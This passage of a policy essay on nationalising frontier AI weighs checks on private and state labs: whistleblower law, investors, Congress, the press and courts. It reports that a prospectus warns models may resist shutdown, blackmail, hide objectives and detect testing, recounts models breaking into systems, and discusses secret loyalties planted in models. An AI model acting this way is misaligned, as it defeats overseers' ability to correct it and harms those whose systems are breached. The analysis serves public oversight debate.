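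Some of these conditions could reach private labs without a takeover. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September 2026 would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Such measures would help stop foreign spies, but a lab could also use the monitoring to find an employee who had spoken to a journalist.

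### What protects private staff

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives employees of frontier labs some protection if they report wrongdoing. Any employee can report that a lab has broken the law, for example by making a false statement about its safety practices. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can also report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken.

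The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack does not count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however large the attack is. An engineer who found that a chief executive was preparing to use AI for a coup would therefore have to report a violation of law rather than a catastrophic risk.

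*Labor Code section 1107*, as published on Public.Law, also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A lab employee therefore could not use the catastrophic-risk provision to report surveillance that current law permits. Contractors have no protection, though labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but an employee can also sue for damages.

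The largest labs must give the covered group an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and brief the board every quarter. These requirements could be valuable when a manager is hiding a problem from the board, but they would be less useful if the chief executive controlled the board.

Congress has considered stronger protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced on 15 May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security without proving that anyone had broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same text, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In late September Grassley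 tried to pass the Act without a formal vote.

The Act was still pending on 5 November, when Legal 500 published *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the current Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| | Lab employee in California | Cleared employee of an intelligence agency |
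|---|---|---|
| Reports the law protects | Violations of law; for some staff, catastrophic risks | Urgent concerns about intelligence activities |
| Who can receive them | Managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority | An inspector general, then the congressional intelligence committees |
| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit | Mostly appeals inside the executive branch |
| Main danger of telling the press | Dismissal, a lawsuit or lost shares | Prosecution and loss of clearance |

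The federal procedure has one advantage over California's, because an inspector general can read classified records and Congress can investigate further. California's attorney general may lack the expertise to judge a warning about a frontier model, and LawAI finds that the office has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

### An AT&T technician and an NSA official

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, objected to the surveillance the NSA carried out after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He learned that AT&T had built a secret room for the NSA and that equipment on its fibre-optic cables was sending the room a copy of the internet traffic passing through the building. Klein kept company documents describing the wiring and retired in 2004. In January 2006 he took the documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which used them in a lawsuit against AT&T.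 The government never prosecuted him.

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to his superiors, congressional investigators and the Pentagon's inspector general about surveillance he considered illegal. He also complained about Trailblazer, an expensive programme that he thought wasted money and neglected privacy. He later spoke to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun, and said he had given her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison.

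In 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges against Drake, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and community service, and called the government's long delay in charging him "unconscionable". By then Drake had lost his career and spent most of his savings.

Klein was safer partly because he had no clearance and the documents belonged to AT&T. He had also retired, so the company could not dismiss him. His lack of access to state secrets, not his private employment, protected him from the Espionage Act. Edward Snowden worked for a private contractor when he leaked NSA documents in 2013, and the government charged him under that Act. An engineer at a private lab who held a clearance for Pentagon work could face the same risk.

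Neither man stopped the surveillance. Klein's evidence gave the public a detailed account of how it worked, but the immunity law of 2008 ended the lawsuit.

### Dissent on the Manhattan Project

Supporters of a single state AI project cite the Manhattan Project more often than any other example. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but they let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure had no visible effect on the project, because he could be replaced and his reasons were kept secret.

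Scientists in Chicago voiced their concerns instead. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. It also predicted a nuclear arms race. Franck took the committee's report to Washington but could not see the Secretary of War, so he left it with an assistant. A few days later, a panel of four leading project scientists considered a demonstration but saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

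Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb effort, then joined 69 colleagues in petitioning President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels in July. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, held on to it, and it reached the Secretary of War's office only on 1 August, while Truman was at the Potsdam conference. Truman never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

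Most project scientists accepted the bomb's use, so a more open process might have led to the same decision. But secrecy kept the critics from finding out how many people agreed with them, and the head of the project they were questioning controlled the delivery of their petition.

The scientists had much more influence once the bomb was public. In late 1945 and 1946, many of them campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Congress created a civilian commission instead. People who had worked for the state could use their expertise to oppose it, but only after the most important decision was public and could no longer be changed.

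### Shares and job protections

Defenders of a takeover can point out that private labs also have powerful ways to keep staff quiet. Kokotajlo risked most of his wealth, and few employees would do the same. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, according to NDTV. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such uncertainty is itself a warning to remaining staff.

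Employees with large shareholdings may also be slow to report something that would reduce their lab's value, and may defend a leader who keeps that value rising. Many OpenAI employees had this reason to defend their leader in 2023. A civil servant on a fixed salary does not have this conflict of interest.

But Congress could remove some of the private obstacles by passing an ordinary law. The pending federal proposals would ban the clauses that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration. Removing the state's obstacles would be harder, because some secrecy about military AI is necessary. The state's penalties are also harsher, since it can imprison a former employee and a company can only hurt one financially.

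Civil servants have job protections that most private staff lack. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees and lets them report a substantial and specific danger to the public even when nobody has broken the law. No federal law gives private AI workers that right. A researcher in an ordinary civilian agency could therefore be safer raising some concerns than one at OpenAI.

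A state AI project might not fall under that law, which excludes the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, and lets the President exempt other units whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Even in a civilian agency, safety researchers might have to meet a harder test than other federal whistleblowers. Courts have required some employees who report wrongdoing as part of their normal duties to prove "actual retaliation". Grassley has proposed restoring the easier test, according to Capitol Releases.

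Protection against dismissal has also weakened. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management completed a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category of policy-related jobs that it estimated would cover about 50,000 positions. These employees cannot appeal a dismissal to the board that normally hears such cases. If the President put the leaders of a state AI project in this category, they would have little more job security than their counterparts at a private lab and fewer other employers to move to.

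### When AI does the research

Staff's power to check a lab by leaving or speaking up depends on the lab needing them, and labs need them less each year. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make it, but the increase is large.

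OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities, and it needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security. A mass resignation would therefore still seriously damage either company. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

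A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was reducing staff numbers across the industry and making it harder to organise the kind of protest that ended Google's part in Maven. Competition for staff will not solve this, because rival labs that automate the same work will also have less reason to hire someone who leaves.

Forethought describes how such a change might happen without anyone planning a coup. A lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse legal but unethical instructions too, but managers persuade the company that this would reduce productivity. Later a leader can ask the system to put a secret loyalty into the next model, and no engineer is left to object or tell anyone.

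If AI systems replaced the staff who would otherwise see evidence of wrongdoing, a president running a state project would not need to prosecute a whistleblower, and a chief executive would not need to threaten to take away anyone's shares. Forethought recommends training AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other AI systems or help anyone get around security. Staff who want their labs to adopt that rule, or to let outsiders check that it works, have the most influence while the labs still cannot run without them.

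## Investors, public money and the press

A lab that needs fewer researchers still needs a great deal of money. Investors and lenders supply much of it to a private lab and can ask what it is for, while Congress approves the spending on a state project on behalf of taxpayers. Investors, lenders and Congress can't restrain a misuse they don't know about, and they have often learned of trouble from reporters.

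### What investors can see and do

Before an investor puts a large sum into a company, the investor's lawyers and accountants review the company's books, contracts and legal disputes, a process called due diligence. They mainly want to know whether the company will make money. They might notice a contract likely to lead to lawsuits, but a secret loyalty inside a model would not appear in the accounts. Large investors sometimes get a seat on the board, which lets them question the chief executive and vote on whether to keep him.

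A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus and then regular financial reports. If the prospectus is misleading about something important, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and it decided not to tell the public. Shareholders in its parent company, Alphabet, found out only because The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. They sued because Alphabet had told them that the risks to its business had not materially changed, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $350 million to settle. The threat of such lawsuits gives a company's lawyers a reason to argue for disclosure.

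Investors can also refuse to provide more money, and a founder's votes are little protection when the company cannot survive without that money. In August 2019 the office-rental company WeWork published a prospectus that revealed huge losses and deals that benefited its chief executive, Adam Neumann. He controlled most of the votes, but WeWork was short of cash and investors would not pay anything near the price it wanted. Neumann resigned as chief executive within six weeks of the prospectus.

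### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to regulators on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission the same day (Anthropic, 2026). It made the prospectus public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, and Google's parent company and Meta have had public shareholders for years. OpenAI had not published a prospectus by December. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that OpenAI was considering waiting for a higher valuation.

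Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX used 38 pages to describe its risks. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation.

Several of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to see what its systems are doing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports the company's further admission that models may realise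 when it is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable.

Anthropic acknowledges that AI could concentrate wealth and power within countries as well as between them. It also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

Anthropic's IPO filing lists the government as a risk to its business. It describes the February ban, the supply chain designation and the June export restrictions, and warns that officials could do similar things again. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, but the company expects official hostility to put off private customers and partners too. It also says its safety positions could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political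 backlash’ over AI safety*). A state laboratory would have no shareholders, so it would not owe them a public account of how the President had treated it.

Anthropic left out some information that outsiders would want. Wang and Soni found no figure for its safety research spending in the draft they reviewed. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power in one sample week in July.

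The warnings did not discourage buyers. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but sold about 980 million at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors may have thought a catastrophe unlikely, but they also had little financial reason to consider the worst one, because it would wipe out every other investment too. The commentator Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

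The filing is more useful as evidence, because a senator or reporter can now quote Anthropic's own lawyers on the limits of its safety tests. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must release its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so the public can also see how the wording changed.

### Who controls the votes

People who bought Anthropic's shares have very little power over its founders. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out the classes of stock:

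| Shares | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other investors | One per share, but always a minority on most matters |
| Class F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on most matters |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake | Elects a majority of the board |
| Class N | Mostly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires |
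| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |

This arrangement prevents investors from forcing Anthropic to cut corners on safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to bend to "either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the arrangement would also prevent investors from removing founders who misused the technology. Removing them would depend on the trust's directors, and Zvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, which is a weaker commitment than Amodei's promise.

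Refusing to supply more capital would not have much effect soon either. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a $26 billion private placement brought in roughly another $105 billion. It owes $69.8 billion within a year under its commitments to buy and lease computing power and other infrastructure, and could pay that more than three times over without any sales. Anthropic is therefore much less exposed to investors now than WeWork was in 2019. That may not last, because the commitments total about $895.4 billion and it will need either very large revenues or new investors to meet them.

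Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers or competitors. Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both took part in the private placement, and Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A rival lab has a commercial motive to expose Anthropic's failures, but Google would now lose money on its Anthropic shares if it did so.

Founder control might make a government takeover cheaper. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) starts with the example of a company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays just compensation, so the whole company would cost about $200 million. The government could instead take 51 percent of the shares for $102 million and still control the board. To control Anthropic's board, it would need only the Class F share and the trust's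 Class T share, neither of which carries any claim to profits.

Porcaro expects that a court would value those two shares above zero, since control of Anthropic is worth a lot, but perhaps far below the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. The president might also need approval from Congress, and engineers could leave. No court has ruled on such a seizure, so this is a hypothesis. If the seizure worked, ordinary investors would keep their shares but lose even the protection of having founders whose wealth depends on the company.

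Accounts differ on whether Anthropic warned investors that the government might seize control of the company. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks, while Porcaro thinks Anthropic's filing may omit this risk.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

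Investors quickly pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft's job offers made the employees' threat to leave believable. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead the share sale, which would have failed if the company collapsed. Some investors considered suing the board.

The investors took the chief executive's side before any independent inquiry into the board's complaint. Their reaction was understandable, because the board had given almost no explanation and investment funds have a duty to protect their clients' money. A law firm's review later found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Even if that conclusion was correct, no one had established it when investors were demanding his return.

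The episode counts strongly against relying on investors to restrain the head of a lab. Investors will oppose a leader whose behaviour threatens their returns, as Neumann's investors did. But if a leader's misuse of AI makes the company more valuable, or they think only he can keep it valuable, they may defend him. If a chief executive used AI to win secret influence over the government, his company might look like an excellent investment until somebody exposed him.

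A takeover would therefore remove investors, who are a weak check on misuse but a real one on waste. If the state left them in place, as it does at defence contractors, secrecy could still keep them from knowing what the company was doing. Securities rules allow a company to leave classified information out of its filings. In July 2025 the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin reported $950 million in losses on a classified programme without telling shareholders what it was building.

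### Spending that Congress controls

The Constitution forbids the government to spend money unless Congress has authorised the spending by law, which is called an appropriation. Congress can attach conditions, such as a ban on using the money for a particular weapon, or refuse to renew the funds. Federal officials who deliberately overspend an appropriation can face criminal penalties, whereas private investors cannot make it a crime for a chief executive to spend their money on something they dislike.

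The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can examine how an agency spent the money and whether the programme achieved its purpose. Unlike shareholders, its auditors would not lose money if they found a problem. At a civilian AI agency with an open budget, they might discover more about misuse than an investor would, especially if Congress let the GAO hire people who understand the models.

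An open budget doesn't guarantee good accounts. The Pentagon failed every department-wide audit from the first, in 2018, through 2025, because it could not produce enough reliable records for the auditors to reach an opinion.

Secret budgets weaken Congress's control much more. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $76.5 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, and the government publishes almost nothing about that budget except the total. Members of a few committees can read the details, but most legislators vote on a bill whose classified sections they have not studied. The CIA kept GAO auditors out for decades, and intelligence agencies can still withhold information about their most sensitive work.

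The Pentagon's most closely guarded work is done in special access programmes, which are closed even to people with top-secret clearances unless they are on an approved list. The department must normally report on these programmes to the defence committees each year and give notice before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programmes, the Secretary of Defense can restrict the details to the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee, a total of eight of Congress's 535 voting members. Those eight cannot discuss what they learn with most colleagues, and probably not with an outside AI expert.

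| | Listed private lab | State project with an open budget | Secret state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the accounts | Shareholders and the public | Congress, the GAO and the public | A few legislators and cleared auditors |
| Who can withhold money | Investors, lenders and customers | Congress | Congress, relying on what those few members know |
| Who can sue over misleading accounts | Shareholders | No equivalent | No equivalent |

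A frontier AI project might be too expensive to hide completely. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes within a year is not far below the budget of the whole 2024 intelligence programme. Legislators would notice if the secret budget nearly doubled, and neighbours would notice the data centres. But they could know that the project existed without knowing what officials asked the AI to do. Once the state had paid for a model, telling it to plan the arrest of opponents would cost almost nothing, so the instruction would not show up in the budget.

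Congress would also have less control if the project earned its own money. Agencies must normally hand their receipts to the Treasury, but Congress can allow exceptions. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a nationalized Anthropic could keep revenue on that scale, its director would have much less need to ask Congress for more money.

### How the Manhattan Project hid $2 billion

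The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and for most of the war Congress paid for it without knowing what it was. Officials put the money into the Army's budget under vague headings such as "expediting production". In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war spending, began asking about a plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to stop, and Truman agreed.

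The project eventually needed so much money that its leaders had to tell some members of Congress. In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues explained its purpose to three leaders of the House of Representatives. Four senators heard the same in June. Those seven promised to get the money through without debate, and their colleagues voted for it on trust. A few more representatives visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1945, after one of them threatened to question the spending in public.

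The Manhattan Project's leaders expected to be held to account. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. That prospect encouraged careful bookkeeping, but it could also encourage officials to produce a spectacular result. Congress still had no say in whether to use the bomb, and most members learned that they had funded it only after Truman, by then President, had used it.

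Defenders of secrecy can argue that the plan worked, since Germany learned little of importance and Congress's leaders consented. But those leaders consented to a weapon for use against foreign enemies. A few legislators would be a much weaker safeguard against a president who might use AI against the opposition, particularly if some belonged to his party and he could prosecute the others for speaking.

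A president may also find money that Congress has not provided. In the mid-1980s Congress barred the government from funding the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. White House officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the profits to the rebels. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales in November 1986.

### What reporters learn from private labs

Two cases from 2026 show what the press can add when labs are private. In May, Google's Gemini model broke into computer systems. Google confirmed the intrusions only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia that one of its models had breached a database belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

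Google's silence is a particularly good test of investors as a source of information, because Alphabet has been listed since 2004. The intrusions went undisclosed for four months despite its duty to keep shareholders informed. Listed companies must promptly report serious cyberattacks on their own systems, but that rule does not clearly apply when a company's model breaks into someone else's. A company as large as Alphabet can also argue that the incident is too small to affect its share price.

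The Journal could publish without asking Google or the government. Google could have dismissed an employee who talked to the paper, but it could not have classified the incident or charged anyone with espionage. Private labs' failures also tend to leave evidence with organizations the lab does not control, such as a foreign health service or Hugging Face, which found its attackers on its own servers.

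Neither case makes private labs look open, so the cases support independent reporting more than they support trusting the firms. Google kept quiet for months about behaviour that other companies could have prepared for, and people cannot protect themselves if they don't know their medical records are at risk. Reporters also discover only some of what happens, so any count of incidents leaves out the ones they miss.

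Misuse by a lab's leader would be harder for journalists to report than an intrusion by a rogue model, which has a victim who may complain. If a chief executive quietly used an unreleased model for political advice, the only evidence might be in the lab's own logs. Journalists would need someone inside the lab who was free to tell them.

### Secrecy by law

The government can classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal crimes or avoid embarrassment. But the officials who decide are usually in the executive branch, and anyone challenging a decision would first have to know that the document existed.

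The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design or make them is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to examine it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act can cover work by a physicist who has never had a government job.

Congress has passed no such law for AI. If it did, an engineer's new training method could become secret as soon as she thought of it, even at a private lab. Strict secrecy about model weights or methods for making weapons could be reasonable. But a rule broad enough to cover everything a powerful model did would also hide who was using it and for what purpose, which citizens would need to know to detect a coup.

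### Can the government stop publication?

Courts have usually protected newspapers that publish classified material. In June 1971 The New York Times began printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed how several administrations had misled the public. The Nixon administration obtained a court order that stopped the paper from publishing more of it for 15 days. The Supreme Court then ruled, six to three, that the government had not justified the ban. Some justices in the majority suggested that prosecutors might still charge the newspapers after publication.

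The government did better when it could rely on the Atomic Energy Act. In 1979 a small magazine, The Progressive, planned an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews and had no access to classified documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin still blocked the article because it might help other countries build the bomb. The government abandoned the case six months later, after a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.

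Most reporting on the misuse of a state AI would resemble the Pentagon Papers more than Morland's article. Readers do not need a model's weights to understand that a president used the model to choose whom to prosecute. But a government could argue that any account of what the model did would reveal its capabilities, and ask a judge to treat such reporting like Morland's article. Even a brief delay in publication could matter if the story concerned an election or an attempt to seize power.

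The Progressive case also shows the value of having many publishers, since the order bound only one magazine and another paper printed the information. But all publishers could still lose their source at once, because the Supreme Court's ruling protects a newspaper that already has the documents, not an employee who could go to prison for supplying them.

### Press passes at the Pentagon

Officials can also make reporting harder without banning any story. In October 2025 the Pentagon told journalists to accept new rules or give up the passes that let them work in the building. The rules let the Pentagon treat a reporter as a security risk for soliciting information, even unclassified information, that officials had not approved for release. Nearly all the major news organisations, including Fox News, refused, and their reporters handed in their passes.

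The New York Times sued in December. In March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that central parts of the policy violated the First Amendment and the right to due process. The Pentagon then closed the area where reporters had worked and required escorts for visits, which led to further litigation. Friedman's ruling shows that courts can protect the press, but many experienced reporters had already been without passes for five months when he issued it.

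Journalists kept reporting on the Pentagon from outside, and most of the important stories about secret programmes have never come from official briefings. Losing access still makes their work harder, because chance conversations in corridors help them work out which official explanations are false.

A private lab can treat journalists just as badly, by keeping them off its premises and refusing to answer critics' questions. Journalists would have no First Amendment claim against the lab, because the amendment restrains the government and not companies, so the Times could not have sued OpenAI on the grounds it used against the Pentagon.

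### Documents the public can demand

State ownership would let reporters request a lab's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to companies. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Act, and sue if the agency refuses. A reporter cannot use it to demand Google's emails about the Gemini intrusions, but could request similar emails if a federal agency had trained the model.

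The agency could then refuse on several grounds. The first exemption in the Act covers information that the government has properly classified for national defence or foreign policy. Judges may inspect the documents, but they usually accept an agency's explanation of why disclosure would be harmful. Another covers records that a different law requires to be kept secret, such as nuclear weapons data. An agency can even decline to say whether a record exists if the answer would reveal a secret.

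The Act also leaves out the President's personal staff and White House bodies that only advise him. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies and makes recommendations, so a court might decide that the Force does not have to answer requests under the Act. A president who wanted to keep an AI project from reporters could try to run it from a similar office.

Freedom of information laws help most with an ordinary civilian project, where the danger of a military takeover is also lowest. While labs are private firms, reporters can request the Pentagon's correspondence with a lab and also question the lab itself, which may want to talk, as Anthropic did during its dispute with Hegseth.

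### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, thinks secrecy is dangerous whoever owns the lab. He argued this in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post for the AI Futures Project, the research group he leads. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

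He estimated that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and he expected the gap to grow. A lab's leaders would fear a public outcry, competitors, and officials who might shut them down. As AI took over the research, they would need to tell fewer people. A few dozen staff might end up responsible for judging whether the most powerful system in the world was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials might decide which of the staff's worries to take seriously.

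Kokotajlo predicts that this group would probably get it wrong. Some faults lead an AI system to hide them or resist correction, and a single such fault could be catastrophic once the system has enough access. A few people in a hurry are less likely to find such a fault than thousands of outside scientists. If the AI did obey the group, they could use it to take over the government. He thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse such power, for instance to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

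He also explains why a private lab might tell the President about its secret project. If the White House didn't know, an employee who exposed the project could prompt the government to shut it down. A President who already knew and approved would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor, and could help discredit the disclosure. Private ownership would then provide little protection, because the White House and the company would be keeping the same secret.

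Having several private labs may not be a safeguard in itself. If each lab kept its best systems secret with the President's help, the public could know almost as little as it would under a single state project. A government takeover would still make secrecy easier to maintain, because the government would no longer need to persuade companies to cooperate, and they could no longer withdraw.

The usual objection to openness is that it helps China. Kokotajlo now believes that competitors are already racing nearly as hard as they can and that Chinese spies will find out about progress anyway, though he once thought that announcing it would make competitors race harder. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This slightly overstates the contrast, since a few members of Congress knew about the project, but Stalin certainly learned more than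 most of them did.

One successful spy operation in the 1940s does not show that secrecy will always fail. Secrecy might work better for model weights, which Kokotajlo also wants to protect, than for the fact that a lab has reached AGI. He suggests that labs publish the scores of their best internal systems once those pass a set level, and publicly explain why they believe the systems are safe, without releasing weights or code. Labs would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers test the models they use internally, under close monitoring, and let employees criticise the safety case without approval.

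He admits that these measures would give some dangerous people information sooner, and he is less sure of the proposals than of the problem. Labs have since adopted parts of the idea. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to publish more about how it uses AI to build its next models. But the company still chooses what to publish, and Google's months of silence about Gemini suggest that a lab may withhold bad news.

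Kokotajlo wants regulation or an executive order to make such reporting compulsory. If the requirement applied to private labs, the state would be helping the public watch them. A state project could adopt the same rules, but a president could revoke an executive order as soon as the results became inconvenient. The rules would therefore need to be in a law that only Congress could change.

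## The checks a constitutional state adds

The best case for putting frontier AI under the state starts from the fact that no president can repeal a law alone, whereas the head of a private lab can often rewrite its safety policy with only the board's agreement. The public has no vote on that policy.

Americans can vote out a president, but not the chief executive of an AI company, such as Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Congress controls the executive branch's spending, and courts can declare its actions unlawful. Citizens could bring constitutional claims against a state project that used AI to read their messages or punish critics, but generally not against a private lab that did the same. Federal officials and military officers swear an oath to support the Constitution, whereas a chief executive's main duties are to the company and its shareholders. These checks matter even if presidents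 are no more honest than chief executives, because they give other people legal power over a president.

A single public project would also find it harder to shift blame for a disaster than several AI labs, which could each blame a supplier or a rival's model. Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar argument about the presidency in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on the President's power to dismiss officials. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". With one president in charge, voters know whom to blame. But Hamilton was writing about dividing one office among several people, not about separate companies, and his argument assumes that voters find out about the fault.

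### How each check would reach a state AI project

| Check | What it could do | When it usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Replace the President or the majority in Congress | After a misuse, though fear of losing may deter one |
| Appropriations | Refuse money or forbid a use of it | Before |
| Congressional hearings | Question officials under oath and demand documents | Mostly after |
| Courts | Order officials to stop | Before or during, if someone with a right to sue knows of the plan |
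| Inspectors general | Read an agency's records, interview its staff and report to Congress | Mostly after, though they can examine a continuing programme |
| Soldiers' duty to disobey | Leave a plainly illegal order undone | Before |

Elections come at fixed times, and a president in a second term cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. Congress could act earlier by funding a model that finds software flaws while forbidding its use against American political groups. The ban works only if Congress can see how officials use the model, which is difficult under a classified budget. Courts hear a challenge only from someone who can show that the government has harmed them or is about to. An inspector general, an auditor inside an agency, can uncover misuse but cannot order the agency's head to end it.

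Soldiers are the last check before the state uses force. An officer's oath, unlike an enlisted soldier's, does not mention obeying the President. Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. When American soldiers were killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of civilians and had them flown to safety. A military court later convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder, although he said he had followed orders. But many soldiers had taken part, and the public learned of the massacre only 20 months later, from a reporter.

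An order to shoot villagers is easy to recognise as a crime, but a soldier ordered to detain everyone on a list compiled by an AI system cannot tell whether the names belong to terrorists or to the President's opponents. The duty to disobey criminal orders also disappears as a check if machines replace the soldiers.

### The steel mills in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would cause a shortage of weapons, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies went to court within hours. A government lawyer told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited the President's power. The judge disagreed, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

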